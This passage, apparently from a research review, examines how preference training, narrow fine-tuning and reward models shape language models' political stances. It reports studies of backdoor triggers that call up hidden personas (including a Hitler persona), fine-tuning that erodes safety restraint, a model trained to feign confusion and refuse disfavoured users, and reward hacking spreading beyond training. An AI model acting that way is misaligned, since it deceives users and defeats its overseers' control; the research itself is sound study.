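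To test what preference training can do with a clear political signal, the researchers had a language model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one in favour of a position and one against it, and always marked the same side as preferred. When they preferred supportive answers, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. When they preferred opposing answers, which the model had rarely given before, DPO moved it only partway towards that position.

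PPO was the only one of the three methods with a separate reward model, so its small effect is some evidence against the idea that chatbots usually acquire political stances through reward models. But the effect depends on the settings. Bhatia and colleagues attribute its small size to the penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting point, and stances moved more when they weakened the penalty.

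Other studies use OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias towards harmless options through the stages of tuning. In one 32-billion-parameter model, training on example answers had no effect on this bias and DPO increased it sharply. The bias never appeared in a sister model that went through the same stages. The DPO comparisons for the first model ranked chat replies, while those for the sister model contrasted strong reasoning with weak reasoning. This bias isn't political, but the result fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation that preference training moved stances so little because the comparisons rarely contrasted different stances.

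*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that bias in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 rose at every stage of tuning, with the largest increase in the first. Its measure of bias is general rather than specifically political. The figure was about 18 per cent in the pretrained model, 36 per cent after training on example answers, 46 per cent after DPO and 52 per cent after reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes.

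The best evidence suggests that training on example answers usually affects a model's political stances more than preference training does, mainly because the answers compared in ordinary preference data rarely differ much politically. The result could be different if a company's raters systematically preferred one side's arguments.

### From trained questions to new ones

To measure how far a stance spreads, researchers need to control which political questions they use in tuning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* with the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. (Liu and Xu's team is different from the one that compared refusals about China and other places.) They selected 200 questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and tuned three base models on paraphrases of some of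 them. They varied the proportion of Democratic answers in the training data from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and repeated the experiment with education and religion in place of party.

On paraphrases of questions in the training data, the models became more one-sided than the data. This happened even on the exact examples they had trained on, so a chatbot can become more partisan than its raters without generalising a political lean to new questions. The unanimity of text-davinci-003 could have arisen this way, although nobody outside OpenAI can check.

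On questions that the training data didn't cover, the models' answers shifted in the same direction but by less. Most of this shift occurred as one side's share rose from 30 to 70 per cent, and more extreme mixtures added little. This is good evidence that tuning on some political questions changes the answers to others. However, the researchers held out individual questions, so a model may have seen a different question about the same issue. Whether the evidence meets the no-example grade depends on whether that counts as coverage.

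Models that finished with reinforcement learning exaggerated the imbalance less than those that finished with example answers or DPO. A further round of balanced example answers could remove a lean, but a balanced round of DPO left most of it in place. A lean was also harder to override if the model had learned it first. When the researchers told two-stage models to ignore earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer, models with a Democratic lean from the start switched on 14 per cent of the Democratic answers they had given, compared with 39 per cent for models that had started neutral and acquired the lean later.

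Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, asked more generally whether RLHF carries over to unfamiliar inputs better than training on example answers alone. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They also tested existing models on instructions unlike those the models were trained on. They used GPT-4 to judge the results of both tests. The RLHF models did better than those trained only on example answers, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their quality also held up better on the least familiar task, instructions with several steps. When the inputs differed less from the training data, both kinds of model lost about the same amount of quality.

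RLHF's advantage came with less variety, mainly among summaries of the same post but also among summaries of different posts. Kirk and colleagues also had the reward model pick the best of 16 summaries from a model trained only to imitate examples. This didn't reduce variety across posts, so the reward model's scores can't fully explain why RLHF did.

If RLHF improves a model's summaries of unfamiliar texts, it may also make the model cautious about politicians who were not in the feedback data. But Kirk and colleagues tested how well a skill transfers, not an unwanted pattern, and none of their tasks was about politics.

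### Searching the tuning data for politics

A shift in stance after tuning shows that tuning changed the stance, but not that the change went beyond the feedback data, which may have contained the same stance. To check for this, Bhatia and colleagues found the training examples most similar to their test questions and classified the stance of each example. In WildChat, 72 per cent were neutral, and in Alpaca, 67 per cent were supportive. The models' shifts towards neutral or supportive stances matched the data, so political generalisation isn't needed to explain them.

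Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, using two language models to classify about 145,000 documents from OLMo 3's example answers and 224,000 from its DPO data. Among the example answers, 2.27 per cent leaned left and 0.36 per cent leaned right. In the DPO data, 1.88 per cent leaned left and 0.42 per cent leaned right. The main pretraining data contained more political content but was less lopsided, with 3.84 per cent leaning left and 2.17 per cent leaning right.

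This rules out the no-politics grade for OLMo 3's tuning as a whole. If the tuned model leans further left than the base model, it may have learned this directly from the political documents in its tuning data. But DPO learns from the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer, and a count of documents doesn't show which side the preferred answers took. The search was also limited to political leanings and policy positions, so it can't show whether the data covered a particular senator.

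Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' stances in eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare. The base model already leaned in the same directions as the tuned versions, though less consistently. The tuned model's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in its example answers, and the base model's correlated at 0.92 with those in the pretraining data. Since all the datasets lean in similar directions, these correlations can't show which dataset a stance came from. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which used US Supreme Court cases, found no significant correlation between models' political leanings and their post-training data.

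The best evidence for the no-politics grade comes from another experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues. They took models they had tuned to favour one group's opinions (the teachers) and had them answer questions from three standard collections, one of which consists of school mathematics problems. They then trained smaller models (the students) on these answers. On the survey questions, students whose teacher favoured a group agreed with that group more than students whose teacher favoured the other group. The researchers found this gap for every tuning method, student model and collection they tried.

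The mathematics answers passed on a political lean even though they contained no political opinions that a search could have found. The researchers had deliberately given the teachers this lean, so it didn't arise from an innocent preference such as a dislike of insults, and no reward model scored the answers. Still, the result makes it more plausible that Grok could have inherited a lean from other chatbots' outputs, as The Decoder suggested, even if xAI had removed everything political from them.

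## Experiments that fine-tune on narrow data

The mathematics experiment was informative because the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. Experiments with narrow fine-tuning have the same advantage. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, often on just a few hundred examples, few enough to read in full. Researchers can also train two copies of a chatbot on opposite answers to the same questions. The copies had the same earlier training, including any feedback data the developer used, so any consistent political difference between them must come from the new answers. This makes narrow fine-tuning the clearest test of how far a political pattern can spread beyond the data used to teach it.

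The simplest tests use openly political data on one topic. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used about 6,000 questions on six topics. Each question had a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They trained four small models on one topic at a time, and the models' stances also changed on the other five topics. For example, training on right-leaning answers about race affected a model's stance on the economy. The topics overlap a little, and a link between two political issues is not very surprising. Later experiments used data that fewer people would consider partisan.

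### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, started with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model already tuned as a chatbot. They prepared 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. On what to tax, for example, the right-leaning answer stressed that taxes on capital and profits discourage investment, while the left-leaning one stressed that capital income goes mostly to the rich. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The researchers screened out other topics with keyword searches and their own reading, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

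The first of the two measures, breadth, is the range of untrained topics on which a model's political lean changes. A judge model scores each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing), and the shift on a topic is the average score after training minus the average before. If answers about prison sentences averaged 0.60 before training and 0.35 after it, the shift would be −0.25.

Both partisan models shifted in the expected direction in all ten of the main areas tested, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste. The shifts averaged about 0.2 in each direction. For the right-leaning model, they ranged from 0.13 on cultural taste to 0.32 on criminal justice. Answers on everyday subjects such as holiday plans and food also shifted. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed, so further training alone doesn't explain the shift.

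The judge was GPT-4.1 itself, whose own political lean could have skewed its judgements. Graham and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 159 questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning option, and counted the letters the models chose. The right-leaning model chose the left-leaning option 23 per cent of the time, and the left-leaning model chose it 84 per cent of the time. Forced choice may exaggerate the lean, but it can't explain a 61-point difference between two copies of the same model.

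They also used the Pew questions and the matching score from Santurkar and colleagues' study. Before training, GPT-4.1's answers matched those of Democrats better than those of Republicans by 0.047. Training on right-leaning economics reduced this difference to 0.008, and training on left-leaning economics increased it to 0.072. The right-leaning model's score with Republicans rose from 0.662 to 0.703, while its score with Democrats did not fall.

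One weakness is that the researchers trained only one model on each set of answers. Their error margins cover the choice of test questions, but not how much the results might vary between training runs on the same data.

The second measure, amplification, is the difference between the shift from fine-tuning and the shift from showing the original model examples in a prompt. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 a prompt with five of the training examples and told it to keep the same style and perspective on all topics.

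On new economics questions, putting the right-leaning examples in the prompt moved GPT-4.1 almost as far as fine-tuning did (0.22 against 0.23). Across the other ten areas, the prompt barely moved the model on average. On criminal justice, it moved the model 0.11 to the left, whereas fine-tuning moved it 0.31 to the right. The left-leaning examples had a much broader effect in the prompt, producing nearly four-fifths of the average shift from fine-tuning. Most of what fine-tuning added beyond prompting was therefore on the right. GPT-4.1 leaned left to begin with, and the researchers found the largest gaps between prompting and fine-tuning where its safety training would normally suppress an answer.

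### Extreme answers and a loss of restraint

Fine-tuning also changed the opinions the models expressed. Graham and colleagues asked each model what it thought about eight subjects: Black people, Jewish people, Asian people, white people, immigrants, transgender people, gay marriage and women in leadership. They asked each question 20 times and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each answer was extreme. They then checked the flagged answers and mostly agreed that they were extreme.

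They also trained models on other kinds of data and asked them the same questions. One dataset had 100 answers about musical taste, in a right-leaning version that preferred country music and a left-leaning one that preferred hip-hop. Another had 50 pieces of workplace advice in the style of a human resources (HR) consultant. The table also gives scores from two tests of 85 prompts each, on a scale from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. The hard-right test covers subjects such as race science and antisemitism. The hard-left test covers the denial of communist atrocities and support for revolutionary violence. Many of these prompts push the model towards an extreme answer, unlike the eight open questions.

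| GPT-4.1 trained on | Extreme answers to open questions | Hard-right test | Hard-left test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further data | 0% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 28% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 1% | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning music | 51% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left-leaning music | 6% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| HR advice | 0% | 0.07 | 0.33 |

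The 28 per cent figure is imprecise because it depends on only eight questions. The model gave extreme answers 70 per cent of the time about Jewish people and never about gay marriage, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 48 per cent. The answers that Graham and colleagues print as extreme also vary a lot in how extreme they are. In one, the model suggests that ethnic groups differ in heritable behavioural traits. In another, it argues that low-skilled immigration lowers wages and costs more than it brings in, which is a common position in mainstream politics.

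The right-leaning economics model also became more extreme on the hard-left test, where it scored even higher than on the hard-right one. If training had only made it more conservative, it shouldn't have become more likely to defend violent revolution. Balanced economics training initially raised the hard-right score as much as right-leaning training did, but the two differed when the researchers reran that test with more samples. In the rerun, the original model scored 0.14, the balanced one 0.29 and the right-leaning one 0.40. The balanced model's score therefore rose more than half as much as the right-leaning model's, even though its training data contained no slanted answers.

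Some of the change therefore looks like a general loss of restraint. Other researchers have similarly found that fine-tuning on almost any dataset can weaken a chatbot's safety training. But a general loss of restraint can't explain the answers to the open questions, where the balanced model never said anything extreme. The right-leaning economics model also became slightly firmer with users who described dangerous delusions, such as a plan to stop taking insulin. It seems to have lost some restraint about politics in general and acquired right-wing views.

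The open questions don't allow a fair comparison of left and right, because most of them name groups that right-wing extremists attack. Questions about landlords or billionaires would have tested the left-leaning models better. When asked separately about landlords, the left-leaning music model called one who collects rent on inherited property "mostly a parasite".

### Balanced answers, tone and dilution

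Fine-tuning on the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right in all ten areas, by about 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues infer that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with what GPT-4.1 would normally write. Their other results suggest two further explanations.

The original model was left of centre, so moving right could mean moving to the middle. On new economics questions, the balanced model's average score fell from 0.54 to 0.50, the exact midpoint of the scale. The academic style may also have mattered more than the content. When the researchers rewrote all the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational tone, with the same content, the balanced answers moved the model by less than 0.02 on average. If the economics itself had right-leaning implications, the rewritten answers should still have moved the model right.

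The conversational tone also reduced the partisan models' average shift, from 0.20 to 0.13 for right-leaning answers and from 0.19 to 0.16 for left-leaning ones. Both models still shifted in all ten areas.

Companies that fine-tune chatbots for business rarely use essays on tax policy, so Graham and colleagues also tried data that a company might use. Training on 62 questions about practical finance, such as pricing and forecasting revenue, produced a shift about three-quarters as large as the economics essays did. The HR advice produced about 90 per cent of the leftward shift, but it is less innocuous than the finance data. It includes an answer advising a manager to treat the use of an employee's pronouns as a baseline expectation of respect, which many Americans would consider a political position.

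Mixing in unrelated data weakened the effect. When the researchers added an equal number of answers on subjects such as programming to the economics answers, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still leaned left in all ten areas. The right-leaning model's average shift fell to 0.02, with statistically significant shifts in only two areas. A commercial chatbot's feedback data is much larger and more varied. If such a dataset's only political content were a few hundred slanted answers, their effect could be too small to detect, especially if they went against the model's existing lean.

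Graham and colleagues repeated the experiments on Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They describe the results as consistent in direction but smaller. The judge's scores only weakly support this description for the rightward shift. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics moved Gemma 0.04 to the right, but balanced economics moved it 0.06 and scientifically accurate answers about food safety moved it 0.03, also to the right, so a shift of this size can occur without right-leaning data. The forced-choice test gave a clearer result. The original Gemma chose the left-leaning option 39 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent after balanced economics, 21 per cent after right-leaning economics and 46 per cent after left-leaning economics.

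### Training data without politics

The economics answers are about taxes and government spending, so the results for models trained on them can meet the no-example grade at most. The music answers come closer to the no-politics grade. They mention no party or policy, but the right-leaning version moved GPT-4.1 about as far to the right as the economics answers did, including by 0.31 on the environment. However, the researchers designed these answers to suggest a conservative, working-class American. One recommends Johnny Cash for children because his lyrics aren't "filthy". That answer contains no political words, but many readers would guess the speaker's politics from it.

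A third set of music answers, written in the voice of a professor who looks down on pop, moved the model right on personal relationships and left on the environment and on politics outside the West. Such a professor doesn't clearly belong to either party, so the results fit the idea that the model was imitating a kind of person rather than just moving along a left-right scale.

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used even less informative data. He trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a tuned Chinese model, to answer a question about their favourite sports team. One copy learned to name 98 teams from coastal American states, and the other learned to name 99 teams from the South. He predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. He then had both models rate their support for nine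 things, such as abortion, gay marriage and the Republican Party, on a scale from 0 to 9.

The ratings changed a lot, but not as Terry had predicted. The two new models mostly gave similar answers, and both expressed more support than the original model for the right to own guns and for abortion. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, while both new models sometimes rated it at 1. When Terry had the Southern model explain a rating of 1, its answers sometimes defended the rating, sometimes corrected it to 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. The coastal model's explanation for one abortion rating was a sentence about anxiety and taco ingredients.

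Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions of any kind, which the original model usually denied having, or that training may have made them less coherent. Both explanations fit the scattered ratings better than a political shift does. A third model, trained on teams from all over the country, would have shown how much of the change was unrelated to region. Although GPT-3.5 seemed to infer users' politics from their football teams, Terry's models did not adopt political views to match their own favourite teams.

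Writing style may be a stronger signal. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. It then rated almost all the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After training on the rewritten excerpts, GPT-4.1 scored significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass test. Adding an equal amount of Wallace's original text to the training data reduced the effect but did not remove it.

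This experiment meets the no-politics grade if the rewritten text carried only Trump's style. But the rewriting model had instructions to imitate Trump, and its text could also have contained traces of those instructions that no reader would notice. Liu, Xu and colleagues' mathematics experiment showed that a political lean can pass from one model to another in this way. Graham and colleagues' data also came from a language model, so the same caution applies to the music results.

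Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (2025), trained GPT-4.1 to name only Israeli dishes when a user asked for a dish. The model then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The dishes and the political answers concerned the same country, so they were more closely related than music and the environment.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models to behave like a particular US president when given a certain numeric code. A code with 16 in the right position, for example, stood for Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data. Some training runs still produced models that could play these presidents perfectly when given the right code, while other runs on the same data failed completely. This shows that behaviour can extend to politicians absent from the data, and that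 a single training run can mislead. Graham and colleagues had only one run for each dataset.

Most of these studies measured stance, but in one, researchers tried to make a model selectively helpful, which is closer to the complaints about refusals. They trained the open model Qwen3-14B to help users who shared its taste in fruit and to hedge or refuse with users who didn't. They then told the model that it supported the Democrats and that the user was a Republican. When asked for the smallest prime number ending in 5, the model claimed to be confused and gave no answer.

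The effect disappeared when the prompt described the user by traits that Republicans tend to share, without naming the party. The researchers judged the effect by reading examples instead of counting refusals. In a companion experiment, they taught the model to agree with users who shared its preferences and disagree with the rest. This training had no significant effect when they switched from fruit to films and used new questions. Even with thousands of examples that taught the model to treat users differently, the behaviour hardly spread to politics.

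### Why one trait might bring others with it

Several of these researchers favour a similar explanation. People's tastes, manners and opinions tend to go together in pretraining text, so training a model to show one trait may also bring out others that usually accompany it. This is a conjecture about what happens inside the model. Graham and colleagues say on slides for their paper that they don't really know the mechanism yet, although their models seem to adopt specific personas.

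Betley and colleagues give the most precise version of the argument. They trained GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it answered requests for a bird species with names used only in the 19th century. The model then behaved as though it were living in that century. For example, it said the US had 38 states. They explain this with Bayes' rule, under which the odds of one hypothesis over another after seeing some data equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the data are under the first hypothesis than under the second.

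The same reasoning applies to the economics answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each right-leaning answer is 1.2 times as likely to come from a conservative character as from GPT-4.1's usual assistant character, and that the conservative starts at odds of 1 to 1,000. Fifty answers would multiply those odds by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, which would put the conservative ahead by about 9 to 1. With numbers like these, even a small dataset can have a large effect.

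But the answers fit a person who is conservative only about economics as well as they fit one who is conservative on many issues, so which character the model adopts depends on which was more plausible before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues think the broader character was. Pretraining text includes many writers from the 19th century, but nobody who writes like them only when naming birds. Similarly, it probably contains more people who are conservative on many issues than people who are conservative only on taxes.

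Some evidence supports this account. Betley and colleagues describe earlier work on harmful medical advice, in which a model that misbehaved only on medical questions needed larger parameters than one that misbehaved generally and fitted the training data equally well. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* applies the same Bayesian reasoning to examples in a prompt. It reports that individually harmless facts about Hitler's life, such as his birth in Austria, can induce weird generalisation without any training. If so, the persona must already be available in the model. This also suggests that the amplification Graham and colleagues measured might have been smaller with more than five examples.

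The account is much better at explaining results than at predicting them, as Betley and colleagues acknowledge. It could have supported Terry's prediction about Southern teams just as easily as the result for country music. One can explain his result afterwards by noting that nobody supports 99 teams, many of them rivals, so his data didn't resemble any real fan. But because the account can explain either outcome, it has not yet been tested much.

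Astral Codex Ten applies the same idea to nice, helpful answers to explain why tuned chatbots tend to lean left. In another version, a model trained to write like an educated person may also adopt the politics of educated people who write online, who are often left-leaning. Training a model to be harmless could have a similar effect if writers who take care not to offend tend to be on the left.

No experiment here tests this conjecture directly, and the evidence is mixed. Style alone can change a model's attitudes, which supports the conjecture. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety advice rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine, and its answers on health became more credulous by 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. But training on the balanced economics answers, which were in educated prose, moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. This is weak evidence against the conjecture,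 because GPT-4.1 already wrote like an educated person and would already have had any politics that came with that style.

Another objection is that a helpful assistant has no obvious politics. If training rewards a model for being obliging and good at coding, the most similar kind of person might be someone who avoids politics and will entertain any view the user proposes. Developers also deliberately influence their models' politics. Some critics suspect that companies train their models not to say anything right-wing, while others think they mostly try to reduce an existing left lean. The conjecture is about what would happen without such efforts, so the behaviour of commercial chatbots can't settle it.

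### How far this carries over to human feedback

Almost all of this evidence comes from training on example answers. The datasets were small and uniform, and researchers often trained on the same data several times. RLHF uses far more varied data, trains on comparisons between answers and penalises drift from the starting model. Each of these differences could limit how far a political pattern spreads.

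No comparable political experiment with reinforcement learning seems to exist, and Graham and colleagues list one as future work. The closest result for preference training is the shift on climate change that Bhatia and colleagues got from comparisons between responses that differed mostly in style. No one has tuned a model on ratings that penalise insults in non-political conversations and then measured the refusal gap between politicians, which would directly test the explanation Semafor offered for the Trump poem.

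Dilution may also be less of an obstacle than the mixing experiment suggests. Betley and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 to adopt a Hitler persona using 90 harmless facts about his life. They gave those examples distinctive formatting and mixed them with ordinary ones, which made up 97 per cent of the data. The model still adopted the persona whenever a prompt had that formatting, but not otherwise. Ordinary data can thus limit a behaviour to prompts that contain a cue without removing it. A politician's name might also work as a cue, although nobody has shown this.

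RLHF also usually trains the chatbot in its normal assistant role, which may help behaviours to spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines this by training models under different prefixes, instructions that set up a character. Researchers first made a model behave under a prefix much as it would by default, then trained a new behaviour under that prefix. The new behaviour spread further outside the prefix in all nine conditions. In one case, a measure of how far cheating for reward stayed within the training context fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. Graham and colleagues found that ChatGPT's usual tone weakened the political shift, which seems to conflict with this result, but the shift still reached all ten areas. Training close to the default character may therefore produce a smaller change that is just as widespread.

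How far the effect spreads also depends on the behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares training a model to be unsafe with training it to be sycophantic, again using example answers. Unsafe behaviour spread to new subjects to a degree that depended on which layers of the network the researchers trained. Sycophancy spread about equally whichever layers they trained, and in the four pairs of subjects reported, it was nearly as common in the new subject as in the one used for training. If human feedback has a similar effect, raters who reward agreement about recipes could teach a chatbot to agree about politics, even with no political comparisons in the data.

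Reinforcement learning can spread a habit beyond the setting where a company rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case from a commercial chatbot. The company rewarded a playful style in an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward happened to favour mentions of goblins and similar creatures. These mentions became more common in that personality and increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI thinks that reinforcement learning let the habit spread and that reusing the model's own answers as training data may have strengthened it.

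The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. A politically uneven habit could spread and persist in the same way, and it would be harder to notice than frequent mentions of goblins.

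## Tests of reward models

RLHF, unlike the training in most of these fine-tuning experiments, uses a reward model, which researchers can test on its own. A reward model outputs only a score, so it can't change the subject or give an incoherent reply, and researchers can compare two answers by scoring both. The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their reward models private, so the published tests use public ones, most of them small.

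### How a reward changes what a chatbot writes

A political lean in a reward model matters only as far as training passes it on to the chatbot. In the ideal case, training ends with the following relationship, which DPO also relies on:

tuned probability of an answer ∝ base probability of the answer × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Scaling the results for each prompt so that they add up to 1 gives the actual probabilities. The base probability comes from the model before reinforcement learning, which has usually already been trained on example answers. β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. When β is large, the chatbot stays close to that model and the reward has little influence. When β is small, even slight differences in reward can determine the answer.

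Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and one scores 0.5 higher than the other. With β = 1, the higher-scoring answer ends up exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, it ends up exp(5), or about 148, times as likely.

When two answers differ in reward by 0.5, the reward model predicts that about 62 per cent of raters would choose the higher-scoring one. At β = 0.1, training makes the chatbot give that answer more than 99 per cent of the time. So even a reward model that predicts its raters' choices perfectly can produce a chatbot that is much more one-sided than they are.

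A reward model's effect on refusals depends on the difference between its scores for a refusal and for a helpful answer to the same prompt. It could score every poem about Trump two points below every poem about Biden without causing extra refusals, as long as it also scored refusals of the Trump request two points below refusals of the Biden request.

An even-handed reward model can also widen an existing refusal gap. Suppose the starting model refuses 20 per cent of requests for a limerick about Senator Hallam and 1 per cent of those about Senator Tilley, and the reward model scores a refusal one point above a limerick for both senators. With β = 0.5, training multiplies both odds of refusal by exp(2), or about 7.4. The chatbot then refuses 65 per cent of the Hallam requests and 7 per cent of the Tilley ones, so the gap grows from 19 points to 58. A refusal gap that grows during reinforcement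 learning therefore does not by itself show that the reward model is politically biased.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning statements

The most direct test of political lean is in Fulay, Brannon and colleagues' *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that clean energy subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money.

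Three public reward models, all trained on standard sets of preference data, each gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average than right-leaning ones. The gap was wider in the larger models, but these also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

This shows that public reward models can have a political lean, but it doesn't show that the lean goes beyond the feedback data, because preference data can itself contain politics. Anthropic's public set of comparisons, which helped to train at least two of the three models, includes a conversation in which the user wants to shoot holes in a Chinese flag and asks whether Biden will throw them in jail.

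### Reward models trained only on truth

Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models of their own on data that was supposed to have no political side. They used four sets of true and false statements:

- TruthfulQA, which contains questions designed to draw out common falsehoods
- FEVER, which contains claims about people and things from Wikipedia
- SciQ, which contains science questions
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study

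Each training example paired a true statement with a false one, and the reward model learned to score the true one higher. The researchers started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models whose pretraining text is public, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They searched the data for political keywords, read the matches, and removed the political items, which made up about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the other datasets. A second search, which used GPT-3.5 on samples of 1,000 examples, also found very little political content.

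Fulay and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets, repeating each of the 12 combinations five times. In 11 of the 12, the models scored left-leaning statements higher on average.

If this result holds up, it meets the no-politics grade, the strongest of the three. Learning to tell true statements from false ones gave the models a political lean on taxes, unions and the death penalty, which their training data didn't discuss. Nobody chose the science questions to suggest a liberal, so the result is also harder to dismiss than the one for GPT-4.1 and country music, for which Graham and colleagues chose music answers to suggest a conservative.

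The researchers considered whether the reward models' political lean came from superficial patterns in wording. If both false and right-leaning statements contained "not" more often, for example, a reward model could score both lower because of that word. To check this, they trained much simpler models that used only sequences of up to three words. If wording explained the lean, these simpler models should have shown it too.

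The simple models leaned the same way as the reward models on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so wording probably explains much of the lean there. On the other three datasets, the simple models' lean had no clear relationship to that of the reward models. At least eight of the nine reward models trained on those datasets leaned left, so most of the finding still holds. However, the control only covers short word sequences, so it can't detect subtler features, such as whether a statement sounds confident or resentful.

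The lean also varied by topic. The table shows the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, so a negative number means that the left-leaning statements scored higher. Each number is the sum of the main effect and the topic's effect that Fulay and colleagues report. The two columns use different reward scales, so the sizes of their numbers can't be compared across columns.

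| Topic | Public reward models | Truth-only reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Both the public models and the truth-only models favoured the right on taxation, although the public models' preference was small enough to be due to chance. The truth-only models also favoured the right on the death penalty, by a wider margin than they favoured the left on most of these topics.

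The differences between topics don't fit well with the idea that models trained on truth score left-leaning statements higher because those statements are more often true. If that were the reason, the lean should be largest on climate change, where one side's claims conflict most clearly with the science. But climate change shows one of the smallest leans in the truth-only models. Labour unions show the largest, and whether unions are good is mostly not a question of scientific fact.

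### How much the truth result can support

The 12 results aren't independent, so 11 out of 12 is weaker evidence than it sounds. All the models come from the Pythia family, and they share four datasets. If Pythia's pretraining text connects falsehood with right-leaning language, every model could have inherited that association.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with the same models trained to prefer the false statements. If those models leaned right, learning the difference between true and false would be responsible. If they still leaned left, the cause would have to be something else, such as the base model or the process of turning it into a reward model. Fulay and colleagues suggest comparing truth with other training objectives in future work, and they say they haven't found the origin of the lean.

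Another problem is that GPT-3.5 wrote the test statements, and its habits may have made one side's statements sound better. When Gemma 2B, a small model, classified the statements, it gave left-leaning ones an average 81 per cent probability of being liberal, but right-leaning ones only a 65 per cent probability of being conservative. Some of the right-leaning statements expressed a conservative idea in language more typical of the left. GPT-3.5 had hardly any trouble telling the sides apart in a sample, but this was not an independent check.

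A more basic problem is that these statements are bare claims, while a reward model learns to score replies to a user. Chatbots in normal use rarely produce political slogans unprompted. A reward model that scores "reduce regulations on businesses" below "increase regulations on businesses" might show no such preference between two essays that a user had requested. It might also score an essay for either side far above a refusal, in which case its political lean would not cause the chatbot to refuse.

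The largest truth-only model is small by current standards. The lean usually grew with model size in the experiment, so the small scale is not a strong reason to expect it to disappear in bigger models. But results from three sizes of one old model family don't show what happens in the reward models that companies use now.

### What a reward model keeps from its base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a score instead of the next word. The rest of the network starts with what it learned in pretraining. If that includes associations between words and values, the reward model may score answers partly by those associations, whatever its raters preferred.

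Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They gave each model a question that calls for a very short answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had it score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the reply. This ranked every possible one-token answer, so the researchers did not have to choose which answers to test.

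Earlier work with this method compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

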